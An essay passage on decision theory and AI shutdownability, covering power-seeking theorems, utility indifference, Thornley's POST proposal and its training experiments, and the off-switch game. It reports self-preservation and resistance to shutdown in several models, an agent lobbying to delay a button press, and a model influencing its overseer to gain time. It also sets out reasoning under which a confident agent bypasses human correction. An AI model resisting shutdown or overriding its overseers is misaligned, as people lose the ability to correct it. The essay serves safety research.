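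This shows that she benefits from being resolute, but not that she has a reason to stick to her plan when Friday comes. Mark Machina (1989) offers a reason, arguing that a risk an agent has taken can still matter to her after it has passed. His example is the mother with one treat to give away, but the parent with the car illustrates the point equally well.

Suppose the coin lands and the older child wins the car. If the parent considers only what is still possible, she is back where she started, with one car and two children who want it. She preferred a toss to giving the car to either child outright, so by that reasoning she should toss again, and keep doing so after every toss. A sensible parent stops after one toss because the younger child has had a fair chance. Machina concludes that it makes no sense to apply separability to people who care about how the branches of a gamble fit together,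 since they have no reason to stop caring about a branch when it doesn't happen.

Hammond takes this seriously. He complains that most critics of expected utility theory haven't fully understood it, but he lists Machina and McClennen among the exceptions.

The parent's case is convincing because she owes each child a chance and has now given both one. It is harder to say what the flat-hunter gained from having had a one-half chance of the better flat. She owes nobody a chance, and the chance she had on Friday morning won't give her a place to live if the second application fails.

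### Has the resolute agent changed her mind?

*Money-Pump Arguments* examines six ways of being resolute and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. Thornley, commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, summarises the main objection to resoluteness by saying that when the time comes to carry out the plan, the agent either acts against her own preferences or has changed them.

Suppose first that on Friday the flat-hunter would still rather have the decent flat, all things considered, but applies again because that was her plan. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because the outcomes already include everything she cares about, so she has no further reason to apply again. She might answer that having the plan made her better off than she would have been without it. He replies that this is a good reason to adopt the plan today, but on Friday following it means giving up a flat she would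 rather have.

Suppose that adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she wants to apply again. She then avoids the loss, but only by replacing the preferences that would have led to it, which hardly defends them. Gustafsson adds that changing one's preferences is an extra option that the decision tree should include. We can then imagine a case where changing them is so burdensome that she would rather not. The same applies if adopting a plan makes her unable to depart from it, though Gustafsson doubts that plans have this effect.

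She might also care about sticking to her plans. The outcomes would then have to include whether she had done so, and she could prefer "the second application, as planned" to "the decent flat, against the plan". Gustafsson objects that having made a plan doesn't by itself give her a reason to follow it. Caring about following it for its own sake would be like caring about a sunk cost.

The best reply is that the flat-hunter's preferences never change, because they were always about the whole gamble. *On The Independence Axiom* gives Thornley this reply, which fits Machina's view. On Friday, she still counts the one-half chance she had and still prefers the plan with the second application, and she acts on that preference. The figures of 6 and 5.63 show what she would want if she had never had that chance.

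This escapes the dilemma. It also avoids the charge that she cares about plans for their own sake, because she cares about the risks she has taken. But she has to explain why a chance that came to nothing should affect where she lives. By Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart, a past chance belongs in the outcome if it is rational to care about it, and then she may not violate independence. If it isn't rational, her preference on Friday is a mistake. She could answer, as kilobug did, that defining outcomes this way would leave the axiom with almost nothing to apply to. So the argument about resoluteness depends on whether chances matter in themselves. They seem to matter for the parent, but I can't see what reason the flat-hunter could give for caring about them.

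### Choosing a policy before the news

Researchers who work on updateless decision theory reject separability for a different reason. Under this theory, which Wei Dai wrote up in 2009, an agent chooses a policy, meaning an action for each thing she might observe. She picks the policy that is best according to the beliefs she had before observing anything, and then follows it. In the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*, Wei Dai says the theory came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. He had argued that the axiom fails when people are uncertain about their own place in the world.

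Derek Parfit's hitchhiker example shows why someone might want to choose this way. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, and a driver will rescue her only if he can tell that she will pay him $100 when they reach the city. If she values her life at $1 million, a policy of paying leaves her with the equivalent of $999,900, while a policy of not paying leaves her in the desert. Once she is in the city, though, separability requires her to keep the $100. One of the essay's readers argues that separability therefore undermines itself, because an agent who accepted it would choose, if she could, to become someone who rejected it.

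Scott Garrabrant drew a more radical conclusion in a 2022 comment that the essay quotes. He thinks every argument for utility functions assumes that an agent who observes something stops caring about the worlds where the observation went differently. He argues that if a good policy can require her to keep caring about those worlds, expected utility theory rests on a mistake.

Another reader replied that an updateless agent still obeys independence when she chooses a policy. She gives up separability, but she still has an ordinary utility function, which she applies to policies instead of single actions. The hitchhiker, for example, pays because paying is part of the policy with the highest expected utility.

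Garrabrant's married couple give up both. After Bob fails to get the job in California, they go to Atlanta as planned, although they would choose Boston if they decided afresh. Like the hitchhiker, they choose a policy before the news and stick to it, but they evaluate policies differently.

An updateless agent can therefore violate independence without falling into a money pump, but being updateless gives her no reason to violate it. The essay's author comes close to saying this in a comment, where he calls the question of how to evaluate a probability distribution orthogonal to the question of which distribution each action leads to. He puts updateless decision theory under the second question, so it is hard to count the theory as support for his view of the first.

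### The dispute over long-run growth

The essay's example of a resolute agent is someone who follows ergodicity economics, the work of the physicist Ole Peters and his colleagues, and tries to maximise the long-run growth of her wealth. The essay argues that she violates independence but can't be exploited, because she evaluates her whole future at once and always sticks to the plan she chose.

Suppose she starts with $100,000 and can bet on ten tosses of a fair coin. A win adds 50% to her stake and a loss takes away 40% of it. If she always stakes everything, her expected wealth grows by 5% per toss. But a win and a loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after five of each she has only $59,049. Staking a quarter of her wealth each time gives the highest long-run growth rate. A win and a loss then multiply her wealth by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, and after five of each she has about $106,400.

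As one reader objected, someone who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, and so satisfies independence, would make the same bets. Another pointed out that sticking to a plan doesn't show that an agent violates the axiom, since agents who satisfy it stick to their plans too. The essay would need a case where an agent who evaluated her options afresh would depart from the plan. These bets don't provide one, because however much she has won or lost, she would choose to stake a quarter again.

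The author answered that the two agents differ when gains and losses only add to or subtract from wealth. With $100,000, his agent would accept an even chance of gaining $60,000 or losing $50,000, because she gains $5,000 on average. The logarithmic agent would refuse, because taking the bet would be worth only as much to her as having $89,443 for certain.

The objector replied that the difference disappears when bets are small. Both agents would accept an even chance of gaining $600 or losing $500. For large bets, he thought the logarithmic agent better served the goal of long-run growth, because ignoring the risk of losing half one's wealth can lead to ruin.

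The author also insisted that the common part C can change how his agent evaluates the whole package. The agent might then refuse the $60,000 bet if C makes wealth multiply but accept it if C only adds to wealth. That would be a real violation of independence.

But this version of the rule brings back the problem it was meant to avoid. Suppose she planned to refuse the bet because C would have made her wealth multiply, and then C doesn't happen. Only an additive bet is left, and she would accept it if she evaluated it afresh. To stick to her plan, she needs a reason to keep counting C. So the growth-maximiser either behaves like an ordinary expected-utility maximiser or has to answer Gustafsson's dilemma like any other resolute agent.

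### A fallback planned early and needed late

Separability determines which fallbacks are worth keeping. If the flat-hunter accepts it and follows Buchak's rule, she should judge her fallbacks by what she will want on Friday, not by how they look today. As long as the decent flat is on hold, the option of making a second application is worth nothing to her, because she knows she won't make it. She shouldn't pay to keep that option open unless she can also bind herself to apply.

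If she is resolute, the second application keeps the value it has in today's plan, but she has to remember how that plan came about. With these utilities, she should plan to apply again only if her chance on Friday is above one in nine. Another flat-hunter with the same preferences and the same bad news, but who had only a 5% chance, will take the decent flat. The two women have the same options on Friday but choose differently because of a chance that neither still has.

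It is also unclear how far back such an agent should look. One of the essay's readers objected that resolute choice needs a special moment when the agent fixes her strategy. A person's life, unlike a model, has no obvious first step. If the flat-hunter counts Friday's application, she needs some reason not to count the flats she failed to get last year.

A resolute agent can still respond to news. If she learns that her second application has only a 50% chance of success, she can change her mind, and a good plan would have allowed for that. The dispute concerns only cases where she learns nothing on Friday that she hadn't already taken into account.

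An expected-utility maximiser, by contrast, can wait until she needs a fallback before deciding which one to use, because she ranks the two the same way today and on Friday, whatever her chance of the better flat was. She still has to make sure in advance that both will be available, and pay for the hold if it is worth the fee.

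## Why an AI agent that values its own options may resist shutdown

An expected-utility maximiser will give something up to keep an option open if she may later want to use it. An AI agent that plans this way has a similar reason to stay switched on, because shutdown would remove the many options it has while running. Some researchers therefore expect such agents to resist shutdown even if nobody designs them to want to survive.

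Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in them, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the largest total reward, where a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value and the discount rate γ is a little below 1. The value of a state is then

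V(s) = R(s) + γ × max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Like the formula for the value of a menu, this formula takes a maximum over the available options. A state is therefore worth more if it leads to more futures that the agent might choose. Shutdown leads only to itself, so the agent has no choices left to make.

### Turner's theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

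POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers is 2/3 on average.

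These figures depend on which reward functions we think are likely. If we are sure that the agent gets the most reward for being off, the off state has the most power. The theorems avoid this problem by taking any reward function and counting the ways its rewards can be shuffled among the states. If an agent can end up switched off, in the left room or in the right room, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them, and being off is best in only two. With a hundred rooms, being off would be best in one assignment out of 101.

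Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. If we take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the possible states, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour ending up somewhere else as favour being shut down. They apply this to the video game Pac-Man, with its usual scoring removed. Most reward functions still make it best to avoid the ghosts, because a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other situations.

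The same theorem implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever in any one particular spot. But the robot can pass through that spot and leave again. Since it can't leave the off state, the only way to avoid staying there is never to enter it.

The theorems assume a finite number of states, which the agent can observe, and a policy that is exactly optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends the power-seeking result to nearly optimal policies. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

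### From reward functions to trained agents

We can predict an agent's behavior by counting shuffled reward functions only if training is about as likely to produce one as another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some are more likely than others.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this point with a thought experiment. Suppose designers replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most shuffled reward functions favour going there. If agents would go there, we have an easy way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because the sheep-counting states are so similar, then the number of states is a poor guide to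 what agents want, and the argument about shutdown fails too. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its actual values, whatever shuffled versions of them would favour.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, connect the argument to training. They consider an agent that has learned a reward function that leads to good behaviour in every state it met in training. The agent now faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Suppose shutting down gives a one-time reward of 3, while carrying on lets the agent repeatedly visit another new state that gives a reward of 1 per visit, for a discounted total of 2. The agent should then shut down. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down gives 1 and carrying on gives a discounted total of 6, so the agent should carry on. Training can't have ruled out either reward function, because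 neither state appeared in it.

This makes resistance to shutdown likely only if the agent is equally likely to learn either function, which Thorstad (2026) finds implausible in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. People apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. Someone who has learned not to steal goats will also not steal an unattended albino snake, even if she has never seen one before. Current AI systems do this too, if imperfectly. Turner has since warned against treating a reward function as a description of an agent's goals, arguing that rewards in training mainly determine how much each experience changes the agent.

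The theorems show that an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to resist shutdown, since any goal it can pursue better while running is enough. They don't give the probability that a trained agent will resist.

### Steering an agent to one of three states

People may also want to redirect an agent without switching it off. Turner gives a small example in which an agent acts for ten steps and gets a reward only for where it ends up, which can be A, B or C. Unless the agent disables the correction mechanism at the start, people will correct it and it will have to go to A.

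Suppose an agent that accepts correction ends up in state A, while one that disables the correction mechanism can choose among A, B and C. If these states are worth 6, 8 and 10, the agent gains 4 by disabling the mechanism. It has a reason to do so unless A is the best state, which is true for one third of the ways to assign the three values to the states. Even then, the agent is indifferent between the two choices, because it could disable the mechanism and still go to A.

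But people want to be able to decide later whether to send the agent to A, B or C. An agent that tolerates all three corrections must find each state at least as good as the other two. All three states then have the same reward, so the agent has no reason to do anything in particular.

We could make the reward depend on the correction itself, giving the agent 1 for ending up anywhere after a correction and 0 otherwise. The agent would then strictly prefer to accept a correction, wherever people want to send it. But if people were happy to leave it alone, it would manipulate them into correcting it if it could.

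The agent should accept a correction that people have decided on, but not provoke one that they haven't. No ranking of final states can express this, because the ranking doesn't depend on what people decided. We could include in the outcome whether the agent interfered with their decision, just as the parent with one car could include whether her decision was fair. But it is hard to define interference so that a capable planner can't find a way around the definition.

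One attempted solution, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve various goals, compared with what that ability would have been had it done nothing. If doing nothing leads to immediate shutdown, disabling the off switch changes that ability enormously, so the agent receives a large penalty. Turner reports that this works only in a fairly narrow range of situations.

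### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) propose that an agent with a shutdown button should shut down when people press the button. It should neither prevent nor cause the press, and any agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. An electric car always earns a reward of 1. A petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. If the agent does nothing to influence them, they press the button after six steps. But it can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or later press.

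In Holtman's simulations, an agent runs a car factory that switches from petrol to electric cars when people press a button. Each step of petrol production is worth 20 to the agent, and each step of electric production is worth 10. The agent gains 10 by delaying the button press one step, and loses only 2 by giving up a petrol car to lobby for a delay. It obeys the button once people press it, but lobbies for a delay whenever it has any power to get one. With enough power, it postpones the press for the factory's whole 25-step life.

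One remedy is to raise the reward for electric cars after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for a delay, at 2 it doesn't lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier press. Designers would have to get this number exactly right in advance. Stuart Armstrong (2015) suggested that the agent could calculate the correction itself when people press the button. This approach is known as utility indifference, and in simplified form it gives the agent

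utility after a press = shutdown utility + (expected normal utility without a press − expected shutdown utility)

The term in brackets makes up the difference between what the agent can expect once the shutdown button is pressed and what it could have expected otherwise. Because its prospects are the same either way, the agent has no reason to use resources to prevent the press or cause it.

But the agent also has no reason to prepare for the button to be pressed. Suppose it would expect a utility of 200 without a press and 100 with one, or 150 with one if it had already ordered batteries. Ordering them would raise its shutdown utility by 50 and reduce the compensation by 50, leaving the total at 200. It therefore won't give up any utility to order batteries in advance. For the same reason, it won't give up any to make the agents it builds obey the button. Soares and colleagues proved that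 the designs they considered fail this last requirement, and concluded that the problem was wide open.

Holtman uses the same balancing idea in a safety layer that also gives the agent a motive to protect the layer's key parts. He proves that the layer meets all the requirements in a large class of worlds, but a sufficiently hostile world may contain forces that can break it. He later found a case in which an agent satisfies every requirement and is still less corrigible than we would like.

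The simple version of utility indifference conflicts with the independence axiom if we describe outcomes only by what the factory produces. After people press the button, the agent prefers having batteries to not having them. Before the press, it is indifferent between two gambles that differ only in whether it will have batteries if people press the button. Unlike the flat-hunter, it never gives anything up for a backup, because the compensation removes any reason to care in advance what happens after the press.

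### Why giving up independence is not enough

Rejecting independence would not necessarily make an agent safer. The agent could still prefer running to being switched off when both are certain, because that preference involves no gamble and so the axiom doesn't restrict it.

An agent that follows Buchak's rule and gives extra weight to the worst outcome can have a stronger motive to resist shutdown than an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose running is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 2, and people will press the button with a probability of one half. With r(p) = p², leaving the button alone is worth 2 + 0.25 × 8 = 4, so the agent gains 6 by disabling it. For an expected-utility maximiser, leaving the button alone is worth 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, so disabling it gains only 4.

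Rejecting independence can also give an agent a reason to tamper when it is indifferent between running and shutdown. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 for certain, while running gives an even chance of 4 or 0. With the same risk function, running is worth 0.25 × 4 = 1, so the agent is indifferent. If people will press the button with a probability of one half, the agent faces a quarter chance of 4, a half chance of 1 and a quarter chance of 0. That is worth

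0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 3 = 0.75

so it would rather settle the matter, either by disabling the button or by pressing it. An expected-utility maximiser that is indifferent between running and shutdown is also indifferent to how likely the press is, and independence is the reason.

Thornley (2024) proved a theorem about agents that can influence such a button. The agent can prevent the press, leave the button alone or press it, which respectively lowers, maintains or raises the probability of shutdown. Thorstad lists six premises:

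- Menu-independence, or option-set independence: the agent ranks two options the same way whatever else is available.
- Transitivity, which is also an axiom of expected utility theory.
- Monotonicity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, it never minds a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.
- Indifference to shifted probability: if it is indifferent between two parts of a lottery, it doesn't mind if probability moves from one to the other.
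- Backward induction: it predicts its later choices and takes them into account now.
- Indifference to attempted manipulation: it cares about the results of tampering with the button, and not about the tampering itself.

Given these premises, an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button isn't pressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

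Monotonicity and indifference to shifted probability both follow from the independence axiom. The agent that wanted to settle the matter violates both and still tampers with the shutdown button, so dropping these premises does not prevent tampering.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley proposes to give up completeness instead. The theorem applies only if the agent prefers one prospect to the other, so he wants agents to have no preference about how long they run. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the moment of shutdown.

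Suppose an agent is writing a memo. Depending on how well the agent works, the memo will score 7 or 6 if the agent shuts down early, and 10 or 8 if it runs longer. An agent that satisfies POST prefers 7 to 6 in a short run and 10 to 8 in a long one, but has no preference between any short run and any long run.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between a short run scoring 7 and a long run scoring 10, it would prefer the long run to a short run scoring 6, and might resist an early shutdown. If it lacks a preference but isn't indifferent, making one option slightly worse need not give it a preference.

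Defenders of completeness argue that such an agent can lose out through a series of swaps. It might exchange the long run scoring 10 for the short run scoring 7, and then exchange that for the long run scoring 8. But its preferences don't force it to make either swap. Thornley suggests that it could follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If its preferences are transitive and it can foresee its choices, it can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference. Like the resolute flat-hunter, it has to take account of options it can no longer reach.

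When all the results are certain, an agent that satisfies POST picks a run length at random and then does as well as it can within that length. Real agents can rarely be certain how long they will run. Cullen, Garland and colleagues explain in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026) that POST, together with some further conditions, implies a rule for gambles. If two gambles allow the same lengths, the agent works out its expected utility given each length, adds these up without weighting them by how likely each length is, and chooses the gamble with the larger sum.

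In one test question, an agent is writing a speech for a mayor. It can accept the current chances of an early or late shutdown, or change them and produce a worse speech.

| Choice | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the chances | 4 (60% likely) | 9 (40% likely) | 6.0 | 13 |
| Change the chances | 3 (30% likely) | 8 (70% likely) | 6.5 | 11 |

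An agent that maximises the expected score changes the chances of shutdown, while one that follows the new rule leaves them unchanged because changing them makes the speech worse whenever shutdown occurs.

The new rule also violates independence. Suppose gamble A gives an even chance of a short run scoring 10 or a long run scoring 0, and gamble B gives an even chance of a short run scoring 0 or a long run scoring 9. The agent chooses A, by 10 to 9. Suppose each is then mixed at even odds with a gamble C that gives a 90% chance of a short run and a 10% chance of a long one, both scoring 0. Both mixtures give a 70% chance of a short run and a 30% chance of a long one. The mixture with A averages 3.6 in short runs and 0 in long ones, while the mixture with B averages 0 in short runs and 7.5 in long ones, so the agent now prefers the mixture with B.

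Wakker's argument therefore implies that an agent that judged A and B afresh would refuse free information about whether C had come up. Thornley's proposal may still be worth adopting despite this drawback, but it gives up more of expected utility theory than just the completeness axiom.

### Training agents not to care when they stop

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, developed a reward function for training agents to satisfy POST, and tested it on simple agents that collected coins in a small grid. An agent plays the same grid repeatedly without remembering its earlier attempts. Its reward for a coin of value c is

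λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the attempt number, k is the number of possible lengths, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen its current length, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, runs come in two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run on its first two attempts. On the third, it gets 0.9 times the basic reward for another long run and about 1.11 times for a short one. Since it can't remember its earlier choices, it can't tell which length earns more, and its best policy is to choose each length half the time. Dividing by m removes the advantage that a longer run would otherwise have.

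Cullen and colleagues extended the method to neural networks. They trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones, each with a button that delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality by how evenly an agent divided its choices between run lengths, from 0 if it always chose the same length to 1 if it chose two lengths equally often. They measured usefulness by the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length of its run.

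Under two standard training algorithms, agents trained with the new reward function scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained with ordinary rewards scored 0. The agents trained with the new function also scored higher for usefulness on the new grids, at 0.74 under both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64. The agents with ordinary rewards did better on the training grids, so Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random may have kept the agents with the new function from learning those grids too closely.

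The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They were trained on 2,048 prompts about tasks such as writing a memo. Each prompt offered a better and a worse option for a short run, and a better and a worse option for a long run. The models then answered 500 new prompts of this kind and 500 with gambles like the one about the mayor's speech, which training had not included. In these gambles, changing the chances of shutdown always raised the expected score but lowered the score for each run length.

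| Model | Neutrality | Average probability of changing the chances | Prompts where changing them was the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.009 | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 0.998 | 30% | 0.6% |
| Llama before training | 0.709 | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 0.999 | 23% | 0% |

The improvement on gambles is impressive because the models had never trained on them. But an agent that satisfied Thornley's condition would never give anything up to change the chances. A model that did so with 30% probability on each of ten independent occasions would have a 97% probability of doing so at least once. Always choosing the more likely answer would remove most of this risk.

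Further tests suggest that Llama learned a cruder rule than intended. It tended not to change the chances even when doing so improved its score for every length. Qwen would change them in that case and was close to indifferent when there was no penalty for changing them. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could gain time by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

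### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that an agent often ought to run for longer, because it can do more good with the extra time. Suppose an agent has two steps to collect coins and can press a button to get three more steps. If it satisfies POST, it chooses the shorter run half the time, however many coins it could collect in the longer one. The usefulness score doesn't count this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length.

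*Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges that this score differs from what we normally mean by usefulness. Thornley answers that agents in the real world will mostly face gambles. When the agent faces a gamble, it follows the rule about sums and doesn't choose at random how long to run, so it can still work well for as long as it runs. This answers part of the objection, but the agent still won't sacrifice any quality to gain time, even when its users would want it to. No experiment has yet measured how much that matters.

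The proposal is meant to keep people safe if an agent has learned the wrong goals, so it would be of little use if POST were as hard to instil as the right goals. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil because the condition is simple and trainers can easily observe how long an agent runs.

Thorstad also questions whether the problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests. His dog would rather eat something foul than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about human wishes may likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. Such an agent violates the theorem's premise that tampering doesn't matter in itself. It might also take the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, which gives it a reason to leave the decision to people.

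### How language models choose

The argument from option value applies most directly to agents that maximise expected utility, which language models may not do. Before the special training, Qwen gave the longer run an average probability of 99.5% when the results were certain. When choosing between gambles, it gave the option with the higher expected score only 62%, and Llama gave it 42%. A model that maximised its expected score would have chosen that option every time. The models might still maximise the expectation of something else, such as a utility that is lower when they interfere with shutdown.

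*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses prompts that offer a model one, two or three points, but attach a period of shutdown or human oversight to the three-point option. The length of the period varies on a scale from 0 to 10. A model with a consistent dislike of shutdown might give up the third point once the period is long enough, and should then also give it up for any longer period. This consistency doesn't establish that the model satisfies the independence axiom, because the prompts involve no gambles.

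Other experiments test directly whether models resist shutdown. Thorstad discusses one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found a way to continue in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others lowered its rate to 2%.

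The models had been told to finish the problems, so many of them may just have been following that instruction. A DeepMind team found that resistance disappeared in three models when the prompt also explained that they should shut down by asking for the next problem. Resistance also disappeared when the prompt said that the models would be wiped and then replaced by a more capable system, even though a model that wanted to keep its options open would have had the most to lose in that case.

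## When an AI agent should leave the off switch to a human

An AI agent that values its own options has a reason to avoid shutdown. But the people in charge also have an option, which is to switch the agent off. If the agent's goal is to get people what they want, and it isn't sure what that is, it can do better by leaving them this option than by acting at once.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can take an action that would have some utility U for the human. She knows U but can't simply write it down, so the robot has only a probability distribution over U's possible values. The robot aims to maximize her utility. It moves first and has three choices.

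- It can act at once, for example by disabling its off switch and going ahead, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means telling the human what it plans to do and waiting. She then either lets it act, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot then never does worse by deferring, and that it does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative. They compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility, because the human's decision reveals whether the action is good before the robot takes it.

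Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Then

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

deferring = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the robot had to decide alone, it would act, since switching itself off is worth 0. The human's option to stop it is therefore worth 3.2, the average loss she would prevent.

Planning agents usually ignore uncertainty about their rewards and work with the average, which here is 2.8. This is harmless only if the agent can't learn more about its rewards, and here the robot can learn from the human's decision. If there were instead a 50% chance that lightning would switch the robot off, leaving the switch connected would be worth only 1.4, so the robot should disable it.

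### Humans who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e

which is more than 2.8 only while e is below about 0.35. If she makes more mistakes than that, the robot serves her better by acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool on her own. It would be irresponsible for the car to show her a big red off switch.

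*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) lets the robot have any beliefs about U and the human make the two kinds of mistake at different rates. Only one kind, stopping good actions, gives the robot a reason to bypass her. If she allows every good action and half of the bad ones, deferring is worth 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. Even if she allowed everything, it would be worth 2.8, the same as acting. But if she stops every bad action and also 60% of the good ones, deferring is worth only 2.4.

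People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this by assuming that the human allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means that she is less reliable. With β = 5, she allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one 17% of the time, so deferring is worth about 4.7. If both payoffs were ten times as large, she would almost never be wrong.

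If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring instead of taking its best alternative is

σ² × (average slope of π) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the value of the action, so the first term is large when the robot is uncertain about that value and the human judges it well. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it equally often but at random. The robot should defer to her when the first term is larger than the second.

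### Why deference fades

An agent that learns what people want will usually become more confident, which leaves less for the human to correct. The table shows how the example changes as the robot becomes surer that the action is good.

| Confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Value of her option | Highest error rate at which the robot should defer |
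|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

At 99% confidence, the robot should bypass anyone who makes a mistake more than about once in 125 decisions. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Harms imagines an agent that can read a person's innermost desires and arranges the world to suit them. If the agent is confident that it knows better than she does, it won't shut down when she tells it to.

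If an agent's confidence is justified, a person may be better off when it ignores her instructions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that an agent that acts on an imperfect person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. But the agent's confidence may be mistaken. Suppose it is 99% sure that an action is good, the true chance is 60%, and the person errs 5% of the time. The agent will act at once, which is worth 2.8 to her on average, although deferring would be worth 5.54. A confident agent has the least reason to leave the off switch alone, even though people need the switch most when that confidence is wrong. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) confirms that an agent with a faulty model of people's values might not obey a shutdown command, and that the resulting losses can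 be large.

If the human never errs and asking her takes no time or effort, even a robot that is 99.99% confident gains a little by deferring. But asking usually does take time or effort. In the example, asking a human who never errs is worth 3.2 to the robot when it is 60% confident, but only 0.08 when it is 99% confident.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information can also give an uncertain robot a reason to disable the switch. Suppose the robot could learn the value of U for certain by reading the human's diary. Disabling the switch, reading the diary and then deciding would be worth 6, more than deferring to a human who might make a mistake.

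### Keeping the agent uncertain

One reply is to build agents that stay unsure enough of their true objective to let people switch them off. Stuart Russell, who helped devise the off-switch game, recommends this approach. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), Holtman, whose own safety layer relies on utility indifference, leaves open whether this uncertainty can remain stable in an agent that keeps learning.

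Designers can't solve the problem by exaggerating the robot's uncertainty. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of being good and the human errs 10% of the time. Acting is worth 9.82 and deferring 8.90. A robot designed to be only 60% confident would defer, losing 0.92 on average each time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from. They advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. But an agent that represents its uncertainty accurately will still defer less as good evidence makes it more confident.

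Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study a robot that learns a human's utilities from her choices. They prove that when she sometimes errs, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utilities, instead of relying on a single best estimate as ordinary neural networks do. A robot that represents this uncertainty may still become too confident to defer.

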